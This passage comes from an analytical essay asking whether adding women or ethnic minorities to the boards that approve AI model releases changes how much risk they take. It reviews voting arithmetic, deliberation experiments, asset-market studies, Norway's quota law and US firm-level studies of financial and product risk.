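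The voting rule matters as well. If release needs all nine votes, a board of nine men, each with a 63% chance of voting yes, will approve 0.63^9, or 1.6%, of models. If four of the nine members are women, each with a 36% chance of voting yes, the figure is 0.63^5 × 0.36^4, or 0.17%. The mixed board is about one-ninth as likely to approve a model, but both boards block almost all of them. If the company can release a model unless all nine members vote to stop it, both boards let almost every model through.

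### When members influence one another

Directors discuss a proposal before they vote, so their votes are not independent. After discussion, a like-minded group often holds a more extreme view than its members started with, which psychologists call group polarization. If most members of a board favour a release, most of the arguments they hear will favour it too, and members who want their colleagues' respect may take a stronger position than they would alone. A board that privately leans six to three may end up voting nine to nothing. A cautious group can move just as far towards refusal.

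Polarization could make a board's composition matter more than a count of members' initial views would suggest. If new members turn a narrow majority for release into a narrow majority against it, discussion may then widen the new majority. The economist Lena Detlefsen and co-authors compared the risks people chose alone with those they chose in groups, and found that groups dominated by men shifted towards more risk. A mostly male board could therefore accept more risk than its members would alone.

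Deciding together can also restrain people. *Two Heads Are Less Bubbly than One* (2009) compared experimental markets made up of individual traders with markets made up of pairs. Prices in the pairs' markets strayed less from the asset's value, and for less time. This suggests that discussion does not always exaggerate members' initial views.

Some members also have more influence than others. Suppose everyone on the board of five men and four women follows the chair's lead. Based on the survey figures, the board would approve 63% of models if the chair is a man and 36% if the chair is a woman, whoever holds the other eight seats. Replacing a chair of one gender with a chair of the other would then change the approval rate as much as replacing four members did when members voted independently.

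The chair usually controls the agenda too, and the choice of which options to put to a vote can change the decision even when no member's opinion changes. Suppose four members want to release a model now, three want a three-month delay but would rather release it now than cancel it, and two want to cancel it but would rather delay it than release it now. If the board votes between release and cancellation, release wins by seven to two. If it votes between release and delay, delay wins by five to four.

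A powerful chief executive may make the rest of the board nearly irrelevant. Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker (2016), in *Board diversity, firm risk, and corporate policies*, cite earlier research which found that companies with more powerful chief executives carry more risk. Its explanation was that nobody checks these executives' decisions, so their companies' results are more extreme.

### Tokenism, critical mass and the voting rule

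A board's only woman may have a vote but little influence. Researchers call such a person a token and offer several explanations for why tokens hold back. Being outnumbered may lower a woman's status in the group. Colleagues may assume that men know more about subjects they consider masculine, which plausibly include technology. Groups of men also tend to argue more competitively, which may discourage some women from speaking.

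According to the idea of critical mass, a minority changes little until it reaches a certain size. Many governments and international bodies have adopted a 30% minimum for women in political bodies, which would be three seats on a board of nine. The voting arithmetic shows no such threshold, since with the survey figures each of the first four women lowers the chance of approval by a similar amount, 6 to 8 percentage points. If there is a critical mass, it must come from how members treat one another.

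*Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) reports the most informative experiment on this. Between 2007 and 2009, the researchers put 470 people into 94 groups of five, each with zero to five women. They randomly assigned each group's number of women and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Before doing a paid task, members had to agree how to redistribute their earnings. They talked for 25 minutes on average and then voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track and measured each person's share of the talking, which would be 20% if all five spoke equally.

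| Women in group | Each woman, majority rule | Each man, majority rule | Each woman, unanimity | Each man, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke about 60% as much as each of the men. Women spoke as much as men only when they held four of the five seats, far above the 30% target. Under unanimity, a lone woman spoke nearly as much as the men, probably because the group could not decide without her. But unanimity also helped lone men, who did 29% of the talking in groups with four women.

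These results count against a single critical mass for every board, because the number of women needed depended on the decision rule. But each combination of rule and number of women had only six to ten groups, so the exact figures are shaky. Karpowitz and colleagues had expected women to do better than they did in majority-rule groups with three women, and they accept that this result may be noise.

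Talking time mattered because the rest of the group saw people who spoke more as more influential. When members privately named the most influential person, nearly 70% of women received no votes from others. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, adds that when women were few and groups decided by majority rule, hostile interruptions outweighed supportive ones, and the women who experienced this seemed less influential to themselves and to others.

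In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert compared the minimum income that groups with different numbers of women chose to guarantee. Under majority rule, mixed groups with mostly women set it $3,580 higher than mixed groups with mostly men, but under unanimity there was no statistically significant difference.

Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is good evidence that changing a group's sex mix can change its decision. The result is only just significant, though, and the test looked for a difference in only one direction. It is also unclear how much the decision had to do with risk, because the experiment cannot separate two motives for a guaranteed minimum. Members did not yet know what task they would do, so the minimum insured them against doing badly at it, but it was also a way of being generous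 to the poor.

Under majority rule, the ratio of talk about children, families and the needy to talk about money rose from 1.04 in mostly male groups to 2.30 in mostly female ones, and men's contributions shifted in the same direction as women's. This resembles the panel effects that other researchers have found among judges, and it would not show up in a count of each new member's own vote.

Women's arguments could also backfire. In mostly male groups under majority rule, the more the women talked about care rather than money, the lower the minimum income the group chose. But Mendelberg and colleagues did not randomise what women said, so some women may have talked more about care because their group already favoured a low minimum.

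A company board with one or two women and a majority rule would match the conditions in which women had the least influence. But directors work together for years, usually under a chair, while the experiment's groups met only once and had no chair. All the participants were non-Hispanic white, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether a lone Black director would also have less influence.

### Teams that choose investments

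In other experiments, groups have made decisions about financial risk. Renerte, Hausfeld and Twardawski (2020) created laboratory "boards" that chose how much to invest, either when the chance of success was fixed or when it depended on the members' own performance, so they could hope to improve their odds. Groups with more men, and groups with more overconfident members, invested too much when success depended on their performance. These effects were weaker when the odds were fixed.

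The second situation is closer to an AI release. The company can add safeguards that change the chance of an accident, and directors have to judge how well these will work. In the approval rule, overconfidence in the company's skill would lower a member's estimate of p, the probability of an accident, without changing the margin m. A test of directors' attitudes to lotteries would not reveal this overconfidence. However, students or other volunteers who overrate their own performance may differ from directors who are judging a safety team's work.

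Business games offer a more realistic setting but usually measure success rather than caution. *Group Gender Composition and Economic Decision-Making* reports on a game at the ESSEC Business School in which randomly selected teams of five students acted as company boards, covering every possible mix of men and women. All-male teams and teams of four women and one man did significantly better than all-female teams. Differences in members' average risk tolerance explained the advantage of the all-male teams but not that of the teams with four women.

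Hoogendoorn, Oosterbeek and van Praag found something similar when they controlled the mix of men and women in teams of business students starting real ventures. Teams with equal numbers had higher sales and profits than teams dominated by either sex. Members of mixed teams also monitored each other more closely, which partly explained their better results. Closer monitoring could help an AI board notice a weak safety test, but it would not necessarily make the board refuse more releases.

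### More caution or less extreme decisions

People who argue that diverse boards handle risk better often combine two different claims. The caution claim is that women or minority members tolerate less risk than white men, so a board becomes more cautious as it gains them. The mixture claim is that any mixed board makes less extreme decisions, because its members are less likely to share blind spots or to accept each other's judgment without checking it.

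The caution claim implies that an all-female board should be the most cautious. The mixture claim implies that a board with both sexes will make less extreme decisions than an all-male or all-female one. Its decisions would vary less, but it would not necessarily approve fewer models on average.

The two claims can predict opposite results. Suppose a safety committee consists of nine men, all former industrial accident investigators. Each alone would accept a model with an expected loss of up to $100 million, while most people in the industry would accept up to $200 million. When the men discuss it, they persuade each other to be even stricter and settle on a limit of $60 million. The company then replaces four of them with women.

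If the caution claim is right, the women will want a lower limit than the men did, and the committee's limit will fall below $60 million. If the mixture claim is right, the new members will question the men's shared assumptions, and the limit will rise. A model with an expected loss of $80 million would fail under the caution claim but might pass under the mixture claim.

The two claims could also conflict when a board's racial makeup changes. Asian Americans were the most optimistic group in Pew's poll on AI. If directors resemble the public, adding Asian-American members to an all-white board should make it less cautious about AI on average. Under the mixture claim, the same change should still lead to more scrutiny.

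A diverse board may or may not make more moderate decisions. Bernile and colleagues argue that directors with similar views and incentives scrutinise each other less, which leads to more idiosyncratic choices. They cite psychology experiments from the 1960s in support, but they also say that a diverse board may argue so much that it struggles to agree, which may make its decisions more erratic.

### Men, women and price bubbles

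Experimental markets can help separate caution from accuracy, because the researchers know the shares' true value. Caution should push prices down, even below that value, while better scrutiny should move them towards it from either direction.

*Thar “SHE” blows?* (Eckel and Füllbrunn, 2015) compared six all-male experimental markets with six all-female ones, each with nine traders. After each of 15 rounds, every share paid 0, 8, 28 or 60 "francs" with equal probability, an average of 24. A share was therefore worth 360 francs before the first round and 24 before the last. Traders in such experiments often create a price bubble, paying far more than a share is worth until the price crashes.

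Prices averaged 74 francs above the true value in the all-male markets and 26 francs below it in the all-female markets. But the women were not significantly more accurate. Eckel and Füllbrunn added up the errors in both directions and found similar totals, 1,854 francs for men and 1,668 for women. The women's markets avoided large bubbles partly by undervaluing the shares, which fits the caution claim. If a board behaved like this, it would block some dangerous AI models and also some worth releasing.

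Before any trading began, the women on average predicted a first-round price of about 105 francs, compared with the men's 205. They also chose safer lotteries in a separate test, but this did not explain the difference between the markets.

Eckel and Füllbrunn also collected data from 35 earlier markets, nearly all with both men and women, and found smaller bubbles where there were more women. The correlation between the share of women and overpricing was −0.48. Nobody had set the share of women in those markets to test its effect, so other differences between the laboratories could have contributed to the correlation.

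When Eckel and Füllbrunn (2017) repeated their experiment in *Hidden vs. known gender effects in experimental asset markets*, but concealed from traders that everyone in the market was of the same sex, they no longer found a significant difference between men and women. They suggest that the original bubbles came partly from traders' expectations about how men or women would behave. A man who thinks other men will bid high has a reason to buy now and sell to them later, even if he doesn't especially like risk.

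Holt, Porzio and Song (2017), in *Price Bubbles, Gender, and Expectations in Experimental Asset Markets*, found that the design of the market also matters. They sorted traders by sex without drawing attention to it. Men and women produced bubbles of similar size when the true value of the share they traded stayed constant, but the men's bubbles were larger when it declined over time, as in the original experiment.

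The most damaging evidence comes from *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?* (Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024). It retested 17 results from four prominent studies in 166 new markets with 1,544 people, following plans published in advance. Only three of the 14 originally significant results replicated, and the average effect was 2.9% of its original size. Neither the sex difference in bubbles nor the link between the share of women and the size of bubbles replicated. This test was larger and better planned than the original studies and deserves more weight, so these markets no longer provide much support for the claim that groups with more women are more cautious.

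### Ethnic diversity and price bubbles

The best-known experiment supporting the mixture claim, *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2014), randomly assigned 180 people in Southeast Asia and North America to 30 markets of six traders. In 16 markets, everyone belonged to the locally dominant ethnic group, while the other 14 included at least one trader from an ethnic minority. The traders saw each other in a waiting room, then traded for real money from separate cubicles, without talking or knowing who had made which offer.

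Prices matched the shares' true values 58% better in the diverse markets. Traders in the two kinds of market had shown similar skill when the researchers tested them individually beforehand. During trading, prices in the diverse markets became more accurate than the traders' individual answers had been, while prices in the homogeneous markets often became less accurate. Traders in homogeneous markets were more likely to accept offers, especially inflated ones, and crashes in those markets were more severe.

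Levine and colleagues think that people trust the judgment of others from their own ethnic group too readily, and that the presence of someone from another group makes everyone check more carefully. In their account, minority traders did not need special knowledge or greater caution to have this effect, and majority traders also priced shares more accurately when the market was diverse. If that is right, even one minority member can change a group's decisions, contrary to the idea of critical mass.

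In *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, the finance professor Jayanth R. Varma objects that the traders in every homogeneous market came from the dominant ethnic group. Without all-minority markets, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of mixing groups from the effect of including minority traders. The similar scores before trading make it unlikely that minority traders were simply better at pricing. But an all-minority market might also have avoided bubbles, in which case mixture would not be the explanation.

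Another difficulty is that the traders mostly set prices too high, so greater accuracy and greater caution would both have lowered them. A stronger test would use a market in which homogeneous groups set prices too low. If diversity raised those prices, greater caution could not explain it. The results Huber and colleagues list do not include ethnic diversity, but so many failures in similar markets are a good reason to want an independent replication of this study.

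Unlike traders, directors also have to reach a decision together. Levine and colleagues attribute the better prices to friction, and warn that it can cause conflict when people have to decide together. An AI board might examine a safety report more carefully because its members don't take each other's judgment on trust, or it might split into camps and leave the decision to the chair.

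## Corporate board diversity and financial risk

Researchers have studied the link between board makeup and risk mostly through company finances. Unlike laboratory groups, which meet once, company boards make decisions over years, and these cumulatively affect debts, profits and share prices that anyone can look up.

Most of these studies measure risk by volatility, which is how widely a company's share returns vary over a year. A volatility of 39% means the return will be within 39 percentage points of its average in about two years out of three. Part of this volatility is systematic risk, which comes from movements in the whole stock market, and the rest is idiosyncratic risk, which comes from the company's own affairs. A share's beta is the percentage by which it tends to rise or fall when the market moves by 1%. Some studies instead use leverage, which is a company's debt as a share of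 its assets, or the volatility of its profits.

All of these are imperfect measures of a board's risk tolerance. Directors can decide how much the company borrows, but share prices also depend on investors' moods, and a sudden rise in the price increases volatility as much as a sudden fall.

### Norway's 40% quota

A quota is the nearest thing to an experiment on real boards, because the government, not the companies, decides that they must change. Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation Effects of Norway’s Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, report that women held about 5% of board seats in Norwegian public companies in 2001 and about 40% by early 2008. Norway passed the law in 2003 and made it compulsory at the end of 2005, and companies that had not complied within two years faced liquidation. A board of nine needed at least four women.

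To estimate the law's effect on risk, Yang and colleagues followed 87 companies in Norway and its three Nordic neighbours from 2002 to 2008, leaving out banks and oil companies. The table shows how much each measure changed in Norway after 2003, compared with the other countries. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the law had no effect.

| Measure of risk | Sample average | Change in Norway | p-value |
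|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 39.0% | −11.4 points | 0.005 |
| Idiosyncratic volatility | 36.5% | −10.0 points | 0.018 |
| Systematic volatility | 11.0% | −2.7 points | 0.170 |
| Beta | 0.63 | −0.20 | 0.030 |

Norwegian companies also became less profitable. Their operating income as a share of assets fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to companies in neighbouring countries, a large drop given the sample average of 6.1%. The fall in both risk and profit is what one would expect from more cautious boards.

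However, the number of women who joined boards is too small to explain the fall in volatility. In this sample, the share of women on Norwegian boards rose by only 7.8 percentage points more than in the other countries. If the women caused the whole fall, each percentage point increase in their share cut volatility by about 1.5 points, so one more woman on a board of nine would cut it by 16 points. At that rate, a rise of 27 percentage points would eliminate volatility, and many Norwegian boards had a larger rise. Either something else was steadying Norwegian shares, or the law affected companies in ways largely unrelated to how many women they appointed.

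The weakest assumption is parallel trends. Yang and colleagues checked it with graphs but had only about two years of data from before the law. They ended the study in 2008 because the financial crisis hit the countries differently, but they measured each company's volatility over the following year, so their last observations still include returns from the crisis.

### Why a quota changes more than sex

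Boards like to appoint former chief executives, but in 1998 women made up only 2% of the chief executives of Norwegian public companies, according to Eckbo and colleagues. When every company needed several female directors at once, many had to choose women from other backgrounds. A company might have replaced a 62-year-old former chief executive with a 45-year-old lawyer who had never sat on a board. If the company then borrowed less, the cause could be the new director's sex, age, profession or inexperience, or the arrival of someone new.

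Researchers can adjust for directors' age and experience, but few companies under a quota changed only one of these. No law has required companies to replace older men with younger, less experienced men, which would provide the best comparison.

In an early draft of their study of the quota, Ahern and Dittmar blamed a loss in company value on the new directors' youth and lack of high-level experience, not on their sex. Other researchers found less change in directors' age and experience. The new women were younger than the average director, but Matsa and Miller reported in a 2012 draft that the women replaced younger men, so boards did not become younger on average. Yang and colleagues found no significant change in directors' average age, though the new boards were slightly more educated. In Eckbo and colleagues' data, the share of directors with CEO experience stayed at about 17%.

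Whether these other changes are a problem depends on the question. A regulator considering a quota for AI companies' boards would want to know the quota's full effect, including the effect of directors' inexperience. But a company choosing between a man and a woman with equal experience would learn little from that figure.

### The dispute over Norwegian share prices

The best-known study of the quota, *The Changing of the Boards* (Ahern and Dittmar, 2012), examined company value rather than risk. Ahern and Dittmar concluded that the quota caused a significant drop in share prices when the government announced it and a large decline in Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. The dispute over these results matters here because the study of Norwegian companies' volatility may have one of the same faults.

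On Friday 22 February 2002, Norway's trade minister unexpectedly told a newspaper that he supported a quota for women on corporate boards. Ahern and Dittmar studied the share returns of 94 companies over the five trading days around the announcement. Companies with all-male boards returned about 3.5 percentage points less than the others. But Eckbo and colleagues found that the minister had publicly withdrawn his support the next day. Share prices hardly reacted on the Friday and fell by about 2% on the Monday. Taken at face value, this suggests that investors were disappointed that the quota had become less likely.

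Even the Monday fall may have been due to chance. Share prices in one country tend to rise and fall together, so 94 companies do not provide 94 independent pieces of evidence. If the average correlation between any two companies' returns is ρ, treating N companies as independent makes the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, too small by a factor of

√(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 94 companies and a typical correlation of 0.1, the true standard error is 3.2 times the one that assumes independence. After Eckbo and colleagues allowed for this, neither the Friday nor the Monday result was significant.

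The same problem could affect the result on volatility, because Yang and colleagues allowed for correlation within each company over time but not between Norwegian companies. For example, if 26 of their 87 companies were Norwegian and the correlation between them was 0.1, the standard error for the Norwegian group would nearly double, and the fall in volatility would no longer be statistically significant.

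The evidence for a decline in Tobin's Q has a different weakness. Ahern and Dittmar used the share of women on each board before the quota as an instrumental variable, because companies with few women had to change the most. But larger companies had more women on their boards, and size affects Tobin's Q directly. Eckbo and colleagues used company size as the instrument and obtained similar results. When they instead excluded five large government-controlled companies, the effect was no longer significant.

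Eckbo and Ødegaard (2026), in *Den norske styrekvoteringen*, conclude that the quota most probably had no effect on the value of listed companies. They point out that a company worried about losing experienced men could have enlarged its board at little cost, yet nearly all companies replaced men instead. Eckbo also co-wrote the critique, so this conclusion is not independent of it. Even if the quota did not change companies' value, it could have changed their risk, because lower profits and lower risk could have offset each other in the share price.

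### Fewer layoffs in Norway

Matsa and Miller (2013), in *A Female Style in Corporate Leadership*, examined what the new boards did. In the 2012 draft, they matched 104 listed Norwegian companies with similar private companies in Norway and with public and private companies elsewhere in Scandinavia. This comparison is stronger than one between countries alone because a recession or new labour law that affected all Norwegian companies would also affect the private ones, so the researchers could subtract its effect.

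Most decisions did not change. Companies under the quota made about as many mergers, acquisitions and joint ventures as other companies. But they laid off fewer workers, and their operating profit as a share of assets fell by about 4 percentage points. The effects were strongest in companies that previously had no women on their boards. Layoffs also fell where directors were older and more experienced, so youth and inexperience are less likely to explain the change.

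Leverage did not change either. *Women on board* (Sila, Gonzalez and Hagendorff, 2016) cites this result and Matsa and Miller's suggestion that risk aversion "may not be a distinctive part" of how women make corporate decisions. Keeping staff during a downturn can even increase financial risk, because the company must pay the same wages out of lower revenue. The directors may have expected to need the workers later or cared more about them. The second explanation would fit the Swedish survey in which women directors scored higher than men on concern for others.

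The study's weakest assumption is that public and private companies would have changed in the same way without the quota. Eckbo and colleagues argue that they would not have, and that the fall in profits was probably unrelated to the quota. The study is still the most useful Norwegian one for judging boards' tolerance for risk, because directors decide on borrowing and acquisitions, while volatility depends partly on investors.

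### Quotas in Pakistan and Germany

Pakistan passed a law in 2017 that requires listed companies to have at least one woman director. Shakeel and Khawaja (2025), in *Gender diversity in corporate boards and firm risk-taking*, studied 49 companies from 2011 to 2022 and concluded that more women on boards led to less debt and steadier profits. They found no significant effect on share-price volatility or on investment in physical assets.

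The study's main estimate is that each percentage-point increase in women's share of board seats lowers leverage by about 4 points. Adding one woman to a board of nine would then lower it by 45 points, more than the sample's average leverage of 36%. This implausible result probably comes from the instrumental variable, a score for the quality of each company's governance. The score includes board diversity and risk management, so it may be related to debt for reasons other than the number of women on the board.

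Shakeel and Khawaja also used difference-in-differences, which gave a smaller fall in leverage, of 16 points, and no significant change in the volatility of profits. This is weak evidence even about Pakistan, because the law did not create two clear groups to compare. The number of companies without a woman director had already fallen from 37 in 2011 to 10 in 2017, and by 2019 it was five. The paper also defines the companies affected by the law as those with women directors, but describes them as those without any when discussing its graphs.

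The German government requires major public companies to have at least one woman among their top executives. *A Gender Quota for Top Executives*, a working paper on this law, found that the number of women in these jobs rose by about two-thirds, with no significant effect on company value or performance. Most of the women took human resources or other specialised roles, where they may have had little say over the company's largest risks. A company could similarly satisfy a quota for an AI safety committee without giving the new members much influence over releases.

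Tiloiu (2025), in *Board diversity attributes and risk-taking*, found that under a mandatory quota, companies with more women on their boards had more volatile profits, the opposite of the Pakistani result. Tiloiu suggests that women directors adopt their male colleagues' attitude to risk, which would explain why risk did not fall but not why it was higher. The study used ordinary linear regression, so the extra volatility may have come from other differences between the companies.

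### Non-stop flights and a diversity index

Bernile and colleagues used flight connections, rather than a law that changes boards, to estimate the effect of board diversity. Directors who live far from a company are more willing to join its board if they can fly there non-stop, so the instrumental variable was the diversity of potential directors who lived one non-stop flight away. A new airline route to a city with a diverse pool of directors makes a diverse board easier to recruit, whether or not the company wants to take fewer risks.

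Their sample contains 21,572 annual observations of American companies from 1996 to 2014, excluding banks and utilities. They scored each board on an index with six equally weighted parts: sex, age, ethnicity, where directors went to college, financial expertise and how many other boards they sat on. In an ordinary regression, an increase of one standard deviation in this index was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in annual volatility. When they used the flights, they estimated a fall of 24 points, 30 times as large.

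The same method produced these estimates for other outcomes, all for an increase of one standard deviation in board diversity:

| Outcome | Change, in standard deviations of that outcome |
|---|---|
| Volatility | about −1 |
| Debt, by book value | −1.22 |
| Debt, by market value | −0.57 |
| Dividends | +1.1 |
| Research and development spending | +0.92 |
| Number of patents | +2.7 |

An ordinary difference in who sits on a board is unlikely to shift a company's patents by 2.7 standard deviations, which would move it from the middle of the range to the top 1%. Directors do not develop the inventions themselves, and most of what determines a company's patents, such as its industry and its engineers, was in place before they joined.

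The method can produce such large estimates because it scales up a much smaller link. An increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of directors within reach raised board diversity by only about 0.05 standard deviations, so the directly observed link between the flights and volatility must have been about 24 × 0.05, or 1.2 points. To estimate the effect of board diversity, the method divides this by 0.05, which multiplies both the link and any error in it by 20. If the flights also lowered volatility by 0.6 points in some other way, the true effect of diversity would be 12 points instead of 24, and if they lowered it by 1.2 points that way, diversity would have no effect.

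A new flight route could affect volatility without changing board diversity, because it also makes it easier for investors to visit the company and for managers to reach customers. Bernile and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when they compared changes in routes with changes in volatility over three years. That comparison rules out lasting differences between cities as the explanation, but not local economic growth, which can happen at the same time as an airport's growth.

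The instrument was also weak. The F-statistic measures how strongly an instrument predicts the variable it is meant to change, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. Bernile and colleagues report a value above 10, but they also report a t-statistic of 2.8, and with one instrument the F-statistic should be the square of that, about 7.8. Weak instruments tend to produce unstable estimates, and the statistically significant ones are often exaggerated.

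The paper instead attributes the gap between 0.8 and 24 points to risky companies deliberately choosing diverse boards to restrain themselves, which would hide most of the benefit in an ordinary comparison. To explain the whole gap, those choices would have to hide about 97% of the effect.

Sex and ethnicity do not seem to explain the effect, whatever its size. When Bernile and colleagues tested the six parts of the index separately with the flight method, none had a clear effect on volatility, though the effect of sex was marginally significant. The index as a whole still had an effect when they removed any one part. They also combined sex, age and ethnicity into a demographic index, and education, expertise and board experience into another. With the flight method, only the second had a significant effect. A company that wanted steadier results would have at least as much reason to look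 for directors from different colleges and professions as to look for more women.

The companies with diverse boards borrowed less but spent more on research, which is risky. That pattern is consistent with the claim that mixed groups examine decisions better, but not with the claim that they simply avoid risk. The estimated reduction in volatility was larger in companies that did a lot of research, as AI companies do, and smaller where many directors had joined under the current chief executive or had served for a long time.

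### Comparing each company with itself

Many other studies have found that companies with more women directors are less risky, and Sila and colleagues investigated why. They collected 13,581 annual observations of 1,960 American companies between 1996 and 2010, again excluding banks and utilities. In an ordinary regression, they also found that an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of women, about one seat on a board of nine, was associated with a beta 0.035 lower, compared with an average of 1.28.

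They then used fixed effects, a method that compares each company only with itself in other years. If companies became less risky after they appointed more women, the link would remain. Instead, it disappeared for all three measures of risk: total, systematic and idiosyncratic. The estimates were about as precise as before, so a loss of precision does not explain this. Companies with many women on their boards were less risky for some lasting reason.

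One possible reason is a company's attitude to social responsibility. A company that takes care to avoid lawsuits and boycotts may have a steadier share price, and may also be keener to appoint women to its board and more attractive to them.

Fixed effects cannot correct for a company's past risk influencing whom it appoints to its board. Sila and colleagues found some evidence of this influence, since doubling a company's volatility lowered the probability that its next appointee would be a woman by 4.5%. They therefore also used a method that allows past risk to affect both present risk and present appointments, with the company's own earlier figures as instrumental variables. The estimated change in beta was +0.003 for a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of women on the board, which is practically zero.

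This finding about appointments also weakens the explanation for the large flight estimate. If risky companies sought diverse boards to restrain themselves, we would expect them to appoint more women, not slightly fewer. But the diversity index covers much more than sex, and Bernile and colleagues still found a negative link between the whole index and volatility with fixed effects. Differences in education or expertise could matter even if the number of women does not.

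Sila and colleagues showed that small changes in method can change the results of instrumental-variable analyses in this field. They used a popular instrument, the proportion of a board's male directors who sit with women on other boards. Women seemed to have no effect on risk when the researchers adjusted for all directors' outside seats, but seemed to reduce it when they adjusted only for men's outside seats, even though the two measures had a correlation of 0.97. With a closely related instrument, women seemed to increase risk.

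Their own approach works only if they have measured everything that changes over time and affects both risk and appointments, or if any unmeasured factors work only through past risk. A new chief executive who cuts debt and recruits women in the same year would violate this condition. But that would make women appear to reduce risk, and the researchers found no reduction. This is the most convincing study of the effect of women on ordinary American boards.

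Research on France reached a similar conclusion. Ammari's *Does board gender diversity affect firm risk-taking* applied a comparable method to data on large French companies from 2006 to 2010, before France had a quota, and found no significant link between women directors and the variability of profits.

### Banks and ethnic diversity

Researchers have linked women in leadership to greater risk mainly at banks. According to Bernile and colleagues, Adams and Ragunathan found that banks with more women on their boards took more risk around the financial crisis, and attributed this to selection. Sila and colleagues cite a study by Berger, Kick and Schaeck in which a larger share of women at the top of a bank led to a riskier portfolio. They also cite research finding that women who enter finance are less averse to risk than women who enter other industries.

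These results fit the earlier example of an industry that attracts unusually bold women. Inexperience could also be a cause, if banks that promote women also promote younger people. Both explanations suggest that results from manufacturers and retailers may not apply to an industry that especially attracts risk-takers, as AI may. Neither suggests that adding women makes boards in general reckless.

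Beck, Behr and Guettler studied bank staff below board level and found, according to Sila and colleagues, that customers of female loan officers were less likely to fall behind on their repayments. The women may have been more cautious, or they may have been better at judging or supervising borrowers, and a measure of losses cannot distinguish between these explanations.

There is much less research on race and ethnicity. Bernile and colleagues report that Giannetti and Zhao found more volatile performance in companies with ethnically diverse boards, but they found no clear effect of ethnic diversity alone in their own data. They acknowledge that the two teams used different samples, instruments and measures of ethnicity. Bernile and colleagues had no record of directors' ethnicity for about 40% of their original sample, so they inferred it from names. This probably misclassified many Black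 Americans, who often have the same names as white Americans, and such errors make a real effect harder to find.

Giannetti and Zhao's result would be the opposite of what happened in the laboratory markets, where ethnic diversity made prices more accurate. Both results could be true, because directors have to agree on a decision and the traders did not. Both studies of companies measured how mixed a board was, so an all-Asian board would count as no more diverse than an all-white one. Neither measured whether Black, Hispanic or Asian directors were themselves more cautious.

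### Why pooling the studies does not settle it

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average. Yang and colleagues cite one by Jeong and Harrison, from 2017, as evidence that companies with more women directors take less risk. But they describe it as correlational, and they argue that meta-analyses in this field inherit the faults of the studies they combine. The average of the results equals

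true effect + average bias + average random error

Adding studies reduces only the random error, not a bias the studies share. For example, suppose women directors have no effect on volatility, but responsible companies are steadier and appoint more women, so every study is biased by 3 points towards finding a fall. If each study also has a random error of about 5 points, a single study would be inconclusive. An average of 100 studies would have a random error of only 0.5 points, and would show a highly significant fall of about 3 points that women directors did not cause.

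Post and Byron's meta-analysis found a positive average link between women directors and company performance. Yang and colleagues note that Post and Byron said they could not claim the link was causal, because only a minority of the studies in the meta-analysis had tried to deal with endogeneity.

A more recent review by Costanza De Acutis, Andrea Weber and Elisabeth Wurm covers 51 studies of gender quotas from 11 countries, according to Board Agenda's *Imposed gender quotas boost board performance* (2024). Most results for company and board performance were favourable, while most for share prices and company value were unfavourable. Limiting a review to quotas removes some of the bias from companies' own choices. But counting results gives a flawed study the same weight as a later one that corrects it, and treats several studies of the same Norwegian companies as separate evidence. The count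 is also weak evidence about risk, since a company can become more profitable by taking either more risk or less.

### The probable sign and size

The best estimate is that adding one woman to an ordinary company board has almost no effect on financial risk. In the ordinary regression by Sila and colleagues, one additional woman is associated with a fall in beta of 0.035, a little under 3% of the average. This is a reasonable upper limit for any reduction, because the regression ignores lasting differences between companies that made women look more cautious than they were. Better methods gave estimates much nearer to zero.

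A quota that replaces a third of a board at once could have a larger effect. The Norwegian results suggest that any effect on financial risk would be a reduction, but the only large estimate is too large to believe, and leverage, which boards control most directly, did not change. Mixing directors of different ages, professions and educations may reduce a company's volatility slightly, by closer to 0.8 points than 24. For race or ethnicity alone, the evidence does not even establish whether diversity raises or lowers risk.

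An effect of 3% would seldom change a board's vote. Suppose a board of nine would accept an AI model with an expected loss of up to $200 million. If its tolerance for accidents changed in the same proportion as beta, which nobody has tested, having one more woman on the board would lower that limit to about $194 million. The board would decide differently only about models with an expected loss between those two figures, and no company can yet estimate the danger of an AI model that precisely.

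## Corporate board diversity and harm to outsiders

Share price volatility measures the risk to a company's investors, but an unsafe product can kill people who own none of its shares. Suppose a company makes heart stents, and its engineers discover that a few have fractured and killed patients. If the board says nothing, doctors may blame the deaths on heart disease, sales will hold up, and the share price will keep its usual volatility of, say, 30% a year. If the board recalls the stents, the price might fall 15% in a day, which would raise that year's volatility to about 34%. A researcher who used volatility to measure caution would rate the board that kept quiet as more careful, even though the recall would make patients safer.

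In the approval rule, part of the loss L falls on the company and the rest on outsiders. Investors bear outsiders' losses only if the company ends up paying for them through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If an accident would cost the company $5 billion and outsiders $15 billion, and courts would make the company repay a fifth of the outsiders' losses, investors stand to lose $8 billion of the $20 billion total. Investors can also reduce their risk by owning shares in many companies, while a patient with a faulty stent has no similar way to spread the harm.

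Women directors may give more weight than men to harm to outsiders, as both the Swedish survey and a survey of American directors suggest. In the American survey, which the accounting firm PwC ran in 2022, 66% of women and 45% of men favoured reducing the impact of climate change even if it hurt short-term financial results (Hsu, Li and Pan, 2024, *The Eco-Gender Gap in Boardrooms*).

### Recalls of medical products

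*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,271 recalls between 2002 and 2013 by 92 listed companies that make drugs, medical devices and similar products. Women held 14% of board seats on average. The researchers compared each company with itself as women's share of its board changed, and adjusted for factors including its sales, number of products, past recalls and proportion of independent directors.

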